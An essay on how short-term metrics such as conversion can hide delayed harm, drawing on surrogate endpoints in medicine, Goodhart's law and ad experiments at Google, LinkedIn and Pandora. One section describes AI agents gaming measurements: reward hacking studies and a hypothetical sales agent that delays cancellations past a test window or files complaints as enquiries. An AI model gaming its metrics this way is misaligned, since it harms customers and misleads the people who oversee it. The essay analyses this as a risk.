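# Short-term business metrics and delayed harm when agents optimize conversion or profit

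## Why an early number can mislead about a later result

Short-term business metrics, such as sales, sign-ups or first-month revenue, are numbers a company can count within days or weeks of changing something. Companies use them to judge web pages, advertising campaigns, sales staff and, increasingly, AI agents, which are programs that use language models to write to customers, set prices and take other actions with little supervision. The harm from a bad sale tends to appear later. Customers cancel, demand refunds or warn their friends, regulators open cases, and some of the harm falls on people whose losses appear in no company's accounts. A person or program that tries hard to raise the early number can therefore look successful while doing harm. A company can wait and judge by the later results (an outcome check), or it can inspect the messages, records and reasoning behind the sales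 (reading the work). Whether waiting is enough depends on how the early number and the later result differ.

Suppose a company sells a subscription at $10 a month and tries two sales scripts, each on 1,000 visitors. The honest script describes the service plainly and brings in 100 subscribers, who all stay for a year. The pushy script brings in 120, of whom 60 cancel after one month and 60 stay for the year.

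| | Honest script | Pushy script | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers won | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| Revenue in month 1 | $1,000 | $1,200 | +20% |
| Total revenue after month 2 | $2,000 | $1,800 | −10% |
| Total revenue after month 12 | $12,000 | $7,800 | −35% |

The cumulative lines cross in the second month, so a manager who compares the scripts after 30 days would keep the pushy one but would drop it after 60. The pushy script makes 20 more sales but leaves the company with 60 lasting subscribers, 40 fewer than the honest script.

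### Conversion, tests and windows

Conversion is the share of visitors who do what the business wants, here 10% for the honest script and 12% for the pushy one. To compare two versions of a product, companies run A/B tests, in which software assigns users at random to one version or the other and analysts compare a metric between the groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the version, so a difference too large for chance must come from the version. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a typical success at Microsoft, where a team tested six designs for a home-search box on the company's property site and the best one raised revenue per user by almost 10%.

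Every test has a measurement window, the period over which analysts count the metric, and nothing that happens after it closes affects the score. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, reports that tests usually last between three days and three months. The experts agreed that their companies care most about results over quarters or years, and that ordinary tests cannot run long enough to observe them.

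Companies use a surrogate metric, a quickly measured number that stands in for a slower result, partly because they don't want to wait. Long-term outcomes are also noisy and barely respond in the short run, as *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) points out, so a test of ordinary size may show no effect. A metric that moves within a week avoids this problem, but *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that metrics that move more readily in the short term tend to be worse at picking up movements in the long-term goal.

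A bug at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gives some idea of how badly a quick metric can err. During one experiment the bug served users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Kohavi and colleagues explain why: people who cannot find an answer search again, and advertisements look more useful beside bad results. Bing's analysts then split the monthly number of queries into a product:

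queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A good search engine should lower queries per session, because people find things faster, and raise sessions per user, because satisfied people come back. Sessions per user became a key part of Bing's evaluation metric. Choosing it required some knowledge of how people search, not just the revenue figure.

### The condition a surrogate must meet

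Medical researchers ran into the same problem earlier, since a trial that waits for deaths can take years. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict criterion. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment must tell nothing more about the final outcome. With T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the final outcome, a simple form of it is:

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

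Prentice stated the condition for rates of death or disease over time. Given the surrogate's history, the rate at any moment must not depend on the treatment. He also required the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome, because otherwise a change in the surrogate would imply nothing about the outcome.

In the subscription example, T is the script, S is whether a visitor subscribes, and Y is the revenue from that visitor over twelve months. Subscribers who heard the honest script bring in $120 each. Those who heard the pushy script bring in $65 on average, because half pay $10 and half pay $120. The criterion fails because the expected revenue from a subscriber still depends on which script they heard.

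The size of the resulting error is easy to work out. A forecaster who values every sale at the old average of $120 expects the pushy script to earn $14.40 per visitor, against $12.00 for the honest one. It earns $7.80. The true difference between the scripts has two parts:

- Extra sales at the old value: (0.12 − 0.10) × $120 = +$2.40 per visitor
- Lower value of each sale: 0.12 × ($65 − $120) = −$6.60 per visitor

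Together they come to −$4.20. The conversion rate reflects the extra sales but not the fall in value per sale. We should expect pressure to cause that fall, because the old average came from people who mostly wanted the service, and pressure works best on people who do not. Combining several early measurements into one forecast (a surrogate index) helps only if some of those measurements differ between willing customers and pressured ones.

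Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. He wrote that a series of blood pressure readings might work for comparing two blood pressure drugs, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, conversion may be a good guide for choosing between two button colours but a bad one for choosing between candid and high-pressure selling, even after years of data on buttons. Platforms told Sigerson and colleagues that a surrogate that performs well for experiments on notifications can be very misleading for experiments on ranking. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about using surrogates at all, because the surrogate must have exactly the same relation to the outcome under every treatment compared.

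### When the surrogate rises and the outcome falls

In the worst case, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a treatment raises the surrogate and a higher surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Criteria for Surrogate End Points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) defined the paradox and showed that it can occur even with surrogates that satisfy several of the formal criteria proposed at the time. The pushy script is a small commercial example. It produces more subscribers, and subscribers bring in more money than non-subscribers under either script, but total revenue drops by a third.

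This happened in cardiology in the 1980s. Heart-attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats died suddenly more often than other survivors, and new drugs could suppress the irregular beats, so doctors reasoned that the drugs must save lives. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that more than 200,000 people a year eventually took them in the United States. Many doctors thought a placebo trial would be unethical, according to Mike Lauer in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), but sceptics got one, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). It compared the drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on two of the drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study*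 (1991).

Fleming and DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make," meaning that a measure can correlate with an outcome without reliably predicting how a treatment will affect it. They thought the most important failure occurs when a treatment also affects the outcome in an unintended way that bypasses the surrogate. Sales pressure can do this, since the same words that close a sale can leave the customer resentful. Doctors who lost a heart patient had little reason to suspect the drug, because such patients often died anyway, so it took a randomized comparison that counted deaths to reveal the harm.

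### Three ways a metric misses harm

Harm to customers is easier to miss than deaths in a clinical trial that runs long enough, and the reasons it gets missed call for different remedies.

**The harm comes after the window.** The cancellations in the subscription example begin in month two, so a 30-day window contains none of them. The company can solve this by running a longer test or by keeping a holdout group, a set of users who stay on the old version long enough for analysts to measure lasting effects. But the pushy script may keep running while the company waits.

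**The harm falls on someone whose losses the company doesn't record.** Suppose that 20 of the pushy script's 60 lasting subscribers have forgotten they subscribed and never use the service. They pay $2,400 over the year, which the company books as revenue, and it lists the 20 as loyal customers. Their loss is an uncounted cost, and measuring for longer only makes the script look more successful. A dark pattern, an interface design that gets people to agree to, pay for or keep something they would refuse if the choice were clear, can produce many such customers. A lawsuit or a fine may eventually bring the harm into the accounts, but only if somebody outside the company notices and acts.

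**The harm is too small or too well hidden to detect.** A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power, the number of visitors needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates under comparison. Confirming a rise in conversion from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800 visitors per group (so the 1,000 in the example would be too few). Now suppose that pressure also raises the rate of serious complaints from 1.0 to 1.5 per thousand visitors. Detecting that takes about 78,000 per group. A test large enough to confirm the gain has about a twentieth of the visitors it would need to find a 50% rise in complaints, and its report will probably read "no significant change". More visitors cure smallness. They do nothing about concealment: if the sales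 agent files complaints as general enquiries, the complaint rate stays flat at any sample size, and somebody has to open the messages.

### Why optimization makes the problem worse

Most of the experts whom Sigerson and colleagues gathered thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. They also suspected that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories. Microsoft's researchers once reported that they had found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. The exceptions mostly involve changes to content quality, aggressive monetization of games, and some pricing tests. Facebook, for instance, removed several quality safeguards from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. Their activity was higher by most measures after a month but lower after two years.

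That evidence is fairly reassuring about ordinary product changes, but it has gaps. Teams usually stop experiments with very large effects early, and systematic public evidence on long-run effects is scarce. The evidence also covers results that the platforms measured, so it reveals little about harm they didn't count. The larger problem is that an ordinary test is closer to passive measurement than to optimization. Someone proposes a change, often for a sensible reason, and the team measures its effect. An optimizer, whether an ambitious sales manager or a program, tries many actions and keeps those that score highest.

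Suppose that one possible sales script in a thousand deceives people so effectively that it outsells every honest script. A company that tests two scripts drawn at random has a 0.2% chance of including a deceptive one. A program that searches 10,000 scripts will find about ten, and because it ranks scripts by sales, it will almost certainly choose one of them. This can happen even when sales and customer value are strongly correlated across all 10,000 scripts.

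*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a mathematical account of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It writes the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, high scores overstate the true value, but pursuing them does not backfire. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, with a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal, metric and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Whether sales tactics have such a tail is an empirical question. Charging people who never agreed to buy looks like a good candidate for an extreme discrepancy, since it can bring conversion close to 100% without making the product more useful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that weak optimization may give no warning, because the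 metric stops tracking the goal only when the search moves beyond typical actions.

Limited resources can produce a similar result without any rare trick. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a platform whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because attention and screen space are finite, the model requires the squares of the four quantities to sum to at most 100. Setting each quantity at 5 reaches that limit and gives a total value of 20. If the metric includes only revenue and engagement, and no quantity can fall below zero, an optimizer maximizes it by raising those two to about 7.1 each and reducing the others to zero. The metric rises from 10 to 14.1 while total value falls from 20 to 14.1. The paper proves more generally that if the optimization settles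 anywhere, everything the metric omits ends at its minimum, because any resources left there could still be used to raise the score.

The theorem assumes a fixed metric, a real trade-off and an optimizer that pushes the metric as far as it can. In the paper's example, the early steps of optimization do good, and in the model, a designer who keeps revising the metric can keep making gains. Adding the missing attributes to the metric may not be enough to prevent harm. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same framework and finds conditions under which a metric can lead to catastrophic results even though it includes every attribute people care about.

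### Stumbling on the gap and exploiting it

An optimizer can settle on a harmful action without any information showing that it is harmful. For example, a program that rotates headlines and keeps whichever sells most has no data on cancellations, so if it settles on a misleading headline, it does so by accident. This differs from an agent that can distinguish what the company wants from what the company measures and exploits the difference. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses the term "reward hacking" when such an exploit targets the reward or the measurement itself, which businesses call gaming.

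Scores alone may not show whether someone is gaming an early metric. An expert at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described a platform where past experiments link engagement at day 7 with engagement at day 60. If someone then sends users a notification every seven days, engagement at day 7 rises and the old link to day 60 no longer holds. The chart looks the same whether the sender sincerely believes in weekly reminders or has read the measurement plan.

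Until recently this distinction mattered mainly for human staff. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) described the possibility of an AI system actively manipulating its metric, but did not study it because the models in its experiments were too weak to attempt it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gave models coding tasks and scored their written reasoning separately for judging whether a solution did the intended job, predicting what the automatic evaluator would accept, and working out how to exploit the gap between the two. Visible cheating appeared only once direct probes also found a measurable signal of this kind of reasoning. Safety behaviour could partly suppress the cheating, so a model may recognise the gap without exploiting it.

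The reverse also happens. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested leading models on small safety puzzles without training them for the task. The models scored high on the visible reward and worse on hidden safety objectives, and some of the behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the puzzle. Neither experiment involved customers, but if an agent behaves well only because it has misread the metric, a company that replaces it with a more capable one can't count on the same behaviour.

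Extending the measurement window from 30 to 90 days will expose many misleading headlines, because the headline program did nothing to time the cancellations. Waiting is less reliable when a sales agent has information about the 90-day window. The agent can offer unhappy subscribers a discount that expires on day 91, which can delay their cancellations until after the window closes.

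## Google's search ads: users who learned to ignore them

Google's search-advertising team dealt with a delayed cost that nobody was trying to hide or postpone. Advertisers pay Google per click, so adding an ad to a results page usually brings in more money the same day. But people who keep seeing irrelevant ads may gradually stop looking at any ads, even good ones. The industry calls this ads blindness, and it calls the opposite effect, when useful ads make people gradually more willing to click, ads sightedness.

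In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, who all worked at Google, measured both on Google's search pages and tried to predict them from numbers available within days. They explained their methods more informally in a blog post, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. Before they had these methods, Google used short-term user satisfaction as a proxy for the long-run effect on users.

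### Why running the test for longer fails

The obvious remedy is to keep an A/B test going for months. One group sees the old ads throughout and the other sees the new ones, and if people are learning to ignore the new ads, the gap in clicks should widen. Unfortunately the gap also moves for other reasons. On any day t it is a sum:

gap(t) = direct effect(t) + learned effect(t)

The direct effect is the difference in how people respond to the two pages that day, regardless of what they have seen before. The learned effect is the change in their habits from earlier exposure. The test measures only the two effects combined. Suppose clicks per ad are 4% lower in the new group in week one and 5% lower in week twelve. People may have learned to click about 1% less. Or they may have learned nothing, and the direct effect grew from 4% to 5% because the holidays arrived or engineers changed another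 part of the system. Or they may have learned to click 2% less while the direct effect shrank to 3%.

Hohnhold and colleagues found that learned effects at Google are often much subtler than direct ones, so a small drift in the direct effect can obscure them. They tried to correct for the drift with statistical models and found it "basically impossible", because too many things can shift the direct effect and it is hard to predict which will interact with the change under test. Even if a model had worked, its answer would have depended so heavily on its assumptions that managers might not have trusted it for a major decision.

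### Comparing people who see the same ads

Their solution was to compare people who see the same page today but saw different pages in the past.

The simpler version adds a post-period, in which both groups get the old ads after the test ends. Because the pages are identical, any remaining difference in clicking must come from habits that people formed during the test. Engineers call a comparison of two identically treated groups an A/A test and normally use it to find faults in the testing system. Google's team also ran one before the test to check that the two groups started out alike. With a post-period, analysts learn nothing about habits until the test is over, which can take several months.

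The cookie-cookie-day design removes the wait. Google's software identified users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. One group of cookies gets the new ads every day. Each day, the software also draws a fresh random sample from a separate, much larger pool, shows it the new ads for that day only, and then returns it to the old ones. Any given cookie is rarely drawn, so the old ads have shaped its user's habits. On day 60, both groups see the new ads, but one has seen them for 60 days and the other for one day. Holidays and system updates affect both groups in the same way, so their effects cancel out when analysts subtract one group's results from the other's.

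| Comparison | First group sees today | Second group sees today | The difference contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A/B test | New ads | Old ads | Direct and learned effects |
| Post-period | Old ads, after months of new ones | Old ads, as always | Learned effect |
| Cookie-cookie-day | New ads, as for months | New ads, for one day | Learned effect |

The design is expensive to run. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, complain that it needs a large pool of users and significant changes to the testing system, and they propose a cheaper method that Microsoft can apply to any ordinary A/B test:

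learned effect = (new group now − new group at the start) − (old group now − old group at the start)

The subtraction removes anything that raises or lowers clicks equally in both groups, but not drift in the direct effect, the problem Google's team could not solve. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge this but say that large interactions between a change and the season are rare in practice. They may well be right about most products. However, Google was looking for small effects, for which even a modest interaction could matter.

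Munro, Jones and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* that cookie-cookie-day gives biased estimates when a system personalises what people see. After 60 days, the long-exposed users have adapted to the system and the system has adapted to them, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

### The learning curve

Because the comparison is available every day, analysts can watch habits change. Hohnhold and colleagues plotted the learned effect for ten changes to ad load and ad ranking. In each case clicking moved towards a new stable level, quickly at first and then more slowly, and an exponential curve fitted reasonably well. If the learned effect starts at zero, the curve is

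δ(t) = γ(1 − e^(−βt))

where δ(t) is the learned change in clicks per ad after t days, γ is the level at which it settles, and β is the speed of learning. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, write the general form as f(t) = γ + αe^(−βt), and setting α = −γ gives the version above.

All ten curves used the same β, meaning the changes differed in how much people eventually learned but not noticeably in how fast they learned it. This makes it possible, in principle, to predict where a curve will end from early data. If β is 0.03 per day, for example, people complete 34% of their learning in two weeks, and a drop of 2.7% by then implies a final drop of about 8%. Extrapolating also magnifies noise, and an error of one percentage point at two weeks becomes almost three in the forecast. The curves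 also describe whole groups, so a smooth line might combine people who suddenly gave up on ads with others who never changed.

### How more ads can bring in less money

To connect habits with money, the 2015 paper splits revenue into six factors. The writer Gwern reproduces the equation in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, a review of experiments on what advertising does to website traffic:

revenue = users × tasks per user × searches per task × ads per search × clicks per ad × price per click

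A task is something a person wants to find out, such as where to stay in Lisbon, and it may take several searches. Take 5,000 users who each have one task a day and search twice for it. Google shows two ads per search, people click on 5% of the ads, and each click earns $0.50:

5,000 × 1 × 2 × 2 × 0.05 × $0.50 = $500 a day

Now Google raises the number of ads per search by 10%, to 2.2. The additional ads are slightly worse, so clicks per ad immediately fall by 4%, to 4.8%, but revenue still rises to $528. Users then start learning to ignore ads, with β = 0.03, and clicks per ad eventually fall by a further 8%.

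| Time since the change | Learned change in clicks per ad | Revenue per day | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 0% | $528 | +5.6% |
| 2 weeks | −2.7% | $514 | +2.7% |
| 36 days | −5.3% | $500 | 0% |
| 90 days | −7.5% | $489 | −2.3% |
| Eventually | −8.0% | $486 | −2.8% |

These figures are invented. A two-week test would show a gain every day. Revenue drops below its old level in the sixth week, and by the end an 11.7% fall in clicks per ad has outweighed the 10% gain in ads per search.

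In Google's own experiments, what users learned about ads changed how often they clicked on them. The team found no statistically significant learned effect on the number of users or on tasks per user, according to the passage Gwern quotes. They suspected this was because Google already paid attention to quality, since experiments on other sites indicated that ads could reduce use of the whole site.

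The third factor, searches per task, can rise when a search engine gets worse, as it did during the Bing bug. Bing's preferred measure, sessions per user, corresponds roughly to the second factor, tasks per user. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a paper from Microsoft, describes the expected effect of worse results, which first increase a search engine's share of queries and later drive people away.

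Clicks can mislead in the same way. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a test on the msn.com homepage that replaced a button for the Outlook.com website with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, clicks on the button next to it by 27%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. The gain on the button then shrank rapidly from day to day. The team concluded that people were clicking because the button no longer did what they expected, and perhaps trying the neighbouring button to see whether it was broken too. They stopped the test halfway through. The decline was a warning, but explaining it required thinking about what users were trying to do.

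### What predicted the learned effect

A company can't run a three-month experiment for every change to its ads, so Google's team built a model that forecasts the learned effect from short-term measurements. In the paper's abstract, they attribute blindness and sightedness to the quality of the ads that people previously saw or clicked on. People who see good ads learn that ads are worth looking at. The team measured quality by how relevant the ad was to the search and how good the landing page (the page that opens after a click) was.

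Google added the model to its overall evaluation criterion, the measure a company uses to choose between two versions of a product. It could then reject a change that raised short-term revenue if the model predicted that the resulting drop in ad quality would lose more revenue later.

Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence behind the model. Each data point was a separate long-term study, usually with about three months of treatment, and they remarked that it was odd to have "extremely small data" at Google. With so few data points, a model with many variables can fit past results well but predict new ones badly. The standard safeguard is to fit the model on some of the studies and test it on the rest, but several of the studies tried similar changes. If near-identical studies are split between the fitting and test sets, the model seems more accurate than it is.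 The team therefore grouped similar studies together when testing and preferred simple models that a person could interpret.

Simplicity also helped Hohnhold and colleagues answer sceptics inside the company, who asked whether the measured effects might come from some peculiarity of long-lived cookies instead of from users' learning. They replied that the effects followed ad quality, and that there was no reason to expect this from a cookie fault. They had also checked that larger changes produced larger effects.

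The model's results leave out changes to the interface, which the team found "much harder to understand from a modeling perspective". This is a serious gap. If a redesign made ads look more like ordinary search results, clicks per ad would rise at once, but relevance and landing pages would stay the same, so a model based on those two measures would have no basis for predicting a later loss. A program that searched for designs with a high predicted long-term value would tend to select this sort of change, even though a person looking at the page would see the problem immediately.

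### The auction and the mobile cut

In 2011, Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear and in what order. A basic ad auction ranks each ad by the money it is expected to bring in immediately, which is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the chance of a click. In such an auction, a misleading loan ad that bids $2 with a 5% chance of a click would be worth 10 cents per appearance and would beat an honest ad that bids $1 with an 8% chance, which would be worth 8 cents. But if each appearance of the misleading ad put people off future clicks worth 4 cents, its real value would be 6 cents and it should lose. Google's revised ranking accounted for the long-term effect of showing an ad and gave more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. Long-term studies helped motivate and evaluate the change.

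The second change was larger. After experiments on mobile phones in 2013 found strong learned effects, Google cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. It introduced one of the steps gradually, adding a tenth of its traffic each week for ten weeks, and kept a holdout group. Clicks per ad rose as soon as a group received the change, because the remaining ads were better, and then kept rising. Groups that had received the change earlier clicked more than groups that had just received it, as would be expected if users were learning.

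Hohnhold and colleagues wrote that the cut dramatically improved measures of user experience, and they forecast that it would raise revenue in the long run. The paper is not quite consistent about this forecast, since its introduction describes the long-term effect on revenue as neutral.

Gwern noticed that the published rise in clicks per ad seems too small to make up for halving the number of ads. The curves show a rise of at most about 20%, which would leave revenue at 60% of its earlier level (0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6), so other factors would have to grow by two-thirds for revenue to break even. He infers that people must have searched far more, perhaps 50% to 60% more per task, but this is speculative. The 20% rise comes from a single step, while the 50% cut in ads is the total for the whole series. If that one step removed, say, 15% of the ads, a 20% rise in clicks per ad would more than cover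 it (0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02). The price of a click may also have changed. Gwern emailed the authors several times for more detail and got no reply.

### Fewer ads or better ones

People disagree about what the mobile cut implies about Google's earlier decisions. On one view, Google had been showing too many ads and had failed to notice, even though advertising is its main business and it runs experiments constantly. If so, companies with less data and less patience are probably making the same mistake. Greg Linden makes the general point in his blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022) that showing fewer ads earns less at first and more later. He explains that a site with more space for ads has to fill it with worse ones, which lowers their average quality. He also lists lower retention among the consequences, which goes further than Google's own measurements of its search users.

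On the other view, Google was already showing about the right number of ads and got better at choosing them. An advertiser may pay a lot for an ad that makes people trust all ads less. Showing fewer ads might not remove it, because a high bid can keep it near the top. Google needed a way to estimate the damage each ad did, and the long-term studies provided one. Mobile was also still a small part of the business in 2013, so neglecting it until then would have been a smaller mistake than it now sounds.

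The two explanations, fewer ads and better ads, are hard to separate. Stanford Graduate School of Business explains in *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* that a search engine scores every ad and gives the most visible places only to those above a threshold. Raising the threshold removes the worst ads first, which leaves fewer and better ads on the page. An experiment to separate the two explanations would have to change the number of ads while holding their quality steady.

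In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied the minimum gap between ads in the mobile news feed from three items to nine, while keeping ad quality constant. The usual gap was six. They used a version of the cookie-cookie-day design, with about a million members in each long-exposed group and about 50 million in the pool. As at Google, members who saw more ads learned to click on them less, and members who saw fewer learned to click more. But these learned effects were much smaller than the immediate ones, and showing more ads still increased revenue.

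This gives some support to the view that ad selection explains much of the result at Google, although a news feed is a different product from a search page. The finding also comes from only three months of data, before most of the effects had levelled off, and listeners to the music service Pandora took far longer to respond fully. LinkedIn's least active members changed the most. They contribute little to any total, so a company that watches total activity could easily overlook them.

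### The limits of a company's evidence about itself

The Google study is persuasive on its main point, that people learn from the ads they see and that ordinary tests don't detect this learning. Its method is logical, and LinkedIn found learning in the same direction with a similar design. The revenue claims deserve more caution because they come from Google employees using data that outsiders cannot examine, and the company had an obvious interest in publishing a result in which serving users well is also profitable.

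The choice of metric also matters, because averages per active user can hide the effect of people leaving. Simionato and colleagues used real click data from 41,768 users to simulate a streaming service that inserts an extra ad between programmes. They assumed that the ads would attract clicks at first and make more people quit. Clicks rose in the first week, and the long-term effect on clicks per active user was close to zero. But the total effect was clearly negative once they counted the clicks lost from people who had quit. Google tracked its number of users separately, but a cookie disappears in the same way whether its owner has switched to another search engine or just cleared the browser.

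Google's method does not account for other people's losses. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that experiments that randomly assign users are not suited to measuring how a change affects advertisers or the websites that carry ads. The revenue equation also puts no value on users' time or annoyance, so if people dislike a page full of ads but keep searching and clicking, the long-term criterion records no harm. Google had reason to cut its mobile ads because irritated users clicked less. Where users have no good alternative or cannot recognise a bad ad, the same calculation could favour more ads.

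### After 2015

Google researchers later proposed an auction that can account for ads blindness, according to PPC Land's *Google research shows ad auction model shift*. In this auction, the ads a user sees in one round change the chance of a click in the next. The proposal is a research design and does not show how Google runs its live auctions.

In an internal 2017 report that is among the documents from the antitrust litigation against the company, Google staff wrote that RPM, normally revenue per thousand searches, had grown 13% year over year in the second quarter, up from 12% in the first. In terms of the earlier equation, RPM is ads per search × clicks per ad × price per click × 1,000. Because the report does not give the ad load, the rise is as compatible with Google having put the ads back as with a lower ad load and better ads that attracted more clicks or higher bids. Staff warned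 that growth might slow once a full year had passed since some key launches, such as the "green badge". This was apparently the green "Ad" label that replaced a yellow one in 2016, the kind of interface change that Google's long-term model had handled least well.

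## Advertising on Pandora and Facebook: a cost that grew and a cost not found

Google published only a forecast of how its cut in mobile ads would affect long-run revenue. The internet radio service Pandora ran a longer experiment on the number of ads it played, and outsiders can use its published figures to check whether the gain from extra ads ever turned into a loss. Pandora's listeners could use the service free with ads between songs, or pay $4.99 a month for a version without ads.

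*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) treats ads as something listeners accept in exchange for free listening. Unlike a subscription fee, the frequency of ads isn't posted anywhere, so listeners have to learn from experience that it has increased, which can take a long time.

### Nine ad schedules

For 21 months between June 2014 and April 2016, Pandora randomly assigned 19% of its listeners to ten groups. It assigned new listeners the same way, and the experiment included almost 35 million people. The control group, with 10% of listeners, got the usual ad schedule. Each of the other nine groups had 1% of listeners and a different combination of ad breaks per hour (3, 4 or 6) and ads per break (1, 2, or alternating between the two).

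On paper the schedules ran from 3 ads an hour to 12, but people heard fewer than that. A break has to wait for the end of a song, and if no advertiser wants to reach that listener, the music just continues. Pandora also changed the schedule only in its mobile apps, which carried about 80% of listening. In the end the lightest group heard 2.74 ads an hour, the control group 3.63 and the heaviest group 5.02. (The paper's abstract says that the heaviest group received more than twice as many ads as the lightest. The averages in the paper put the difference at 84%.)

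The grid let the researchers separate the effect of the number of interruptions from the effect of the number of ads. Listeners responded mostly to the number of ads. One extra single-ad break per hour reduced listening by 2.0%, and one extra two-ad break reduced it by 4.1%. The researchers also found weak evidence that people prefer short, frequent breaks to long, rare ones.

The number of ads people heard also varied a lot within each group, partly because of how much they listened. Advertisers limit how often the same person hears an ad, so Pandora runs out of ads for people who listen all day, and they hear fewer per hour. A naive analyst would conclude that hearing fewer ads made them listen more. Goli and colleagues avoided this error by using only the differences between the randomized groups.

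### A loss that took a year to appear

Each extra ad per hour reduced listening in the final month by about 2.1%, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points. Results across the groups lay close to a straight line, so there was no threshold below which ads did no harm.

The early estimates were much smaller. The researchers expressed them as an elasticity:

elasticity = % change in hours listened ÷ % change in ads per hour

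One extra ad raised the ad load 27.6% above the control group's, so a 2.1% loss of listening gives an elasticity of roughly −0.07. The researchers recalculated the elasticity for each month as if the experiment had ended there, and the estimate started at about −0.02. A test of a month or two would have understated the eventual loss by a factor of about three.

The gap in listening between the groups with the heaviest and lightest ad loads kept growing for a year and mostly levelled off after 12 to 15 months. About half of the effect had appeared by January 2015, roughly six months in. Three months, the usual length of Google's long-term studies, would have been too short to show the full effect.

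To find out how people cut down, Goli and colleagues split the total into three factors:

hours per listener = share still listening × days per active listener × hours per active day

One more ad per hour lowered the number of people who used Pandora at all in the final month by 0.92%, the number of days each listener used it by 0.95%, and the time they listened on those days by 0.40%. These declines account for about 40%, 42% and 18% of the lost listening, respectively. The researchers suggest that something external, such as the length of a commute, often decides how long a session lasts, which would explain why the ads reduced daily listening time less than they reduced the number of listeners and the days they listened.

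In January 2015, after half a year, one extra ad per hour had reduced total listening by almost 1%. Hours per active day had fallen by only 0.04%, too small to distinguish from zero, so a team using that as its early metric would have missed the decline.

### Subscriptions, and a wrong answer from past records

Some listeners responded to the ads by paying to avoid them. Each extra ad per hour raised the share of people with a subscription at the end of the experiment by 0.145 percentage points. It raised the share who had stopped listening by 0.34 points, more than twice the increase in subscribers. Among listeners aged 18 to 24, the increases were 0.09 points for subscribing and 0.33 for leaving, while among those over 55 they were almost equal, at 0.21 and 0.22.

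Goli and colleagues then asked whether Pandora could have learned all this without an experiment. They applied standard statistical methods to the records of the 18 million people in the control group, whose ad loads differed for ordinary commercial reasons.

| Method | Effect of one more ad per hour on listening | Effect on the share with a subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized experiment | −2.1% | +0.145 points |
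| Records, simple comparison | −3.5% | −0.097 points |
| Records, adjusted for age, location and earlier behaviour | −6.3% | −0.145 points |

Estimates from the records exaggerated the harm to listening and got the direction of the effect on subscriptions wrong. Adjusting for more differences between listeners, which analysts normally expect to help, made both estimates worse. The adjusted estimate for subscriptions happened to have exactly the right size but the wrong sign.

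The wrong answer was plausible. If ads spoil the free service, people may never get into the habit of using it, and so never think of paying for it. Goli and colleagues point out that economic theory could easily accommodate this explanation. An analyst could not have told from the records that it was false, and a forecast trained on those records would have repeated the error.

### More ads an hour still meant more ads heard

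The loss of listening grew, but that doesn't make it a reversal like the invented Google example, where extra ads eventually brought in less money. The paper does not report how many ads each group heard in total, but multiplying its averages for ads per hour and hours listened in the final month gives a rough estimate.

| Group | Ads per hour | Hours in final month (control = 100) | Ads heard (control = 100) |
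|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 2.74 | 101.8 | 77 |
| Control | 3.63 | 100.0 | 100 |
| Heaviest | 5.02 | 97.1 | 134 |

The group with the heaviest ad load heard 38% more ads per hour than the control group but listened 2.9% less, so it still heard about 34% more ads in total.

The calculation is crude because the hours include ad-free listening by subscribers, and because the hours come from the experiment's last month while the ad rates are averages for almost the whole experiment. But neither problem is likely to change the sign of the result. The extra subscribers in the heaviest group amount to about 0.2% of listeners, and listening with ads would have had to fall by about 28% to cancel the gain.

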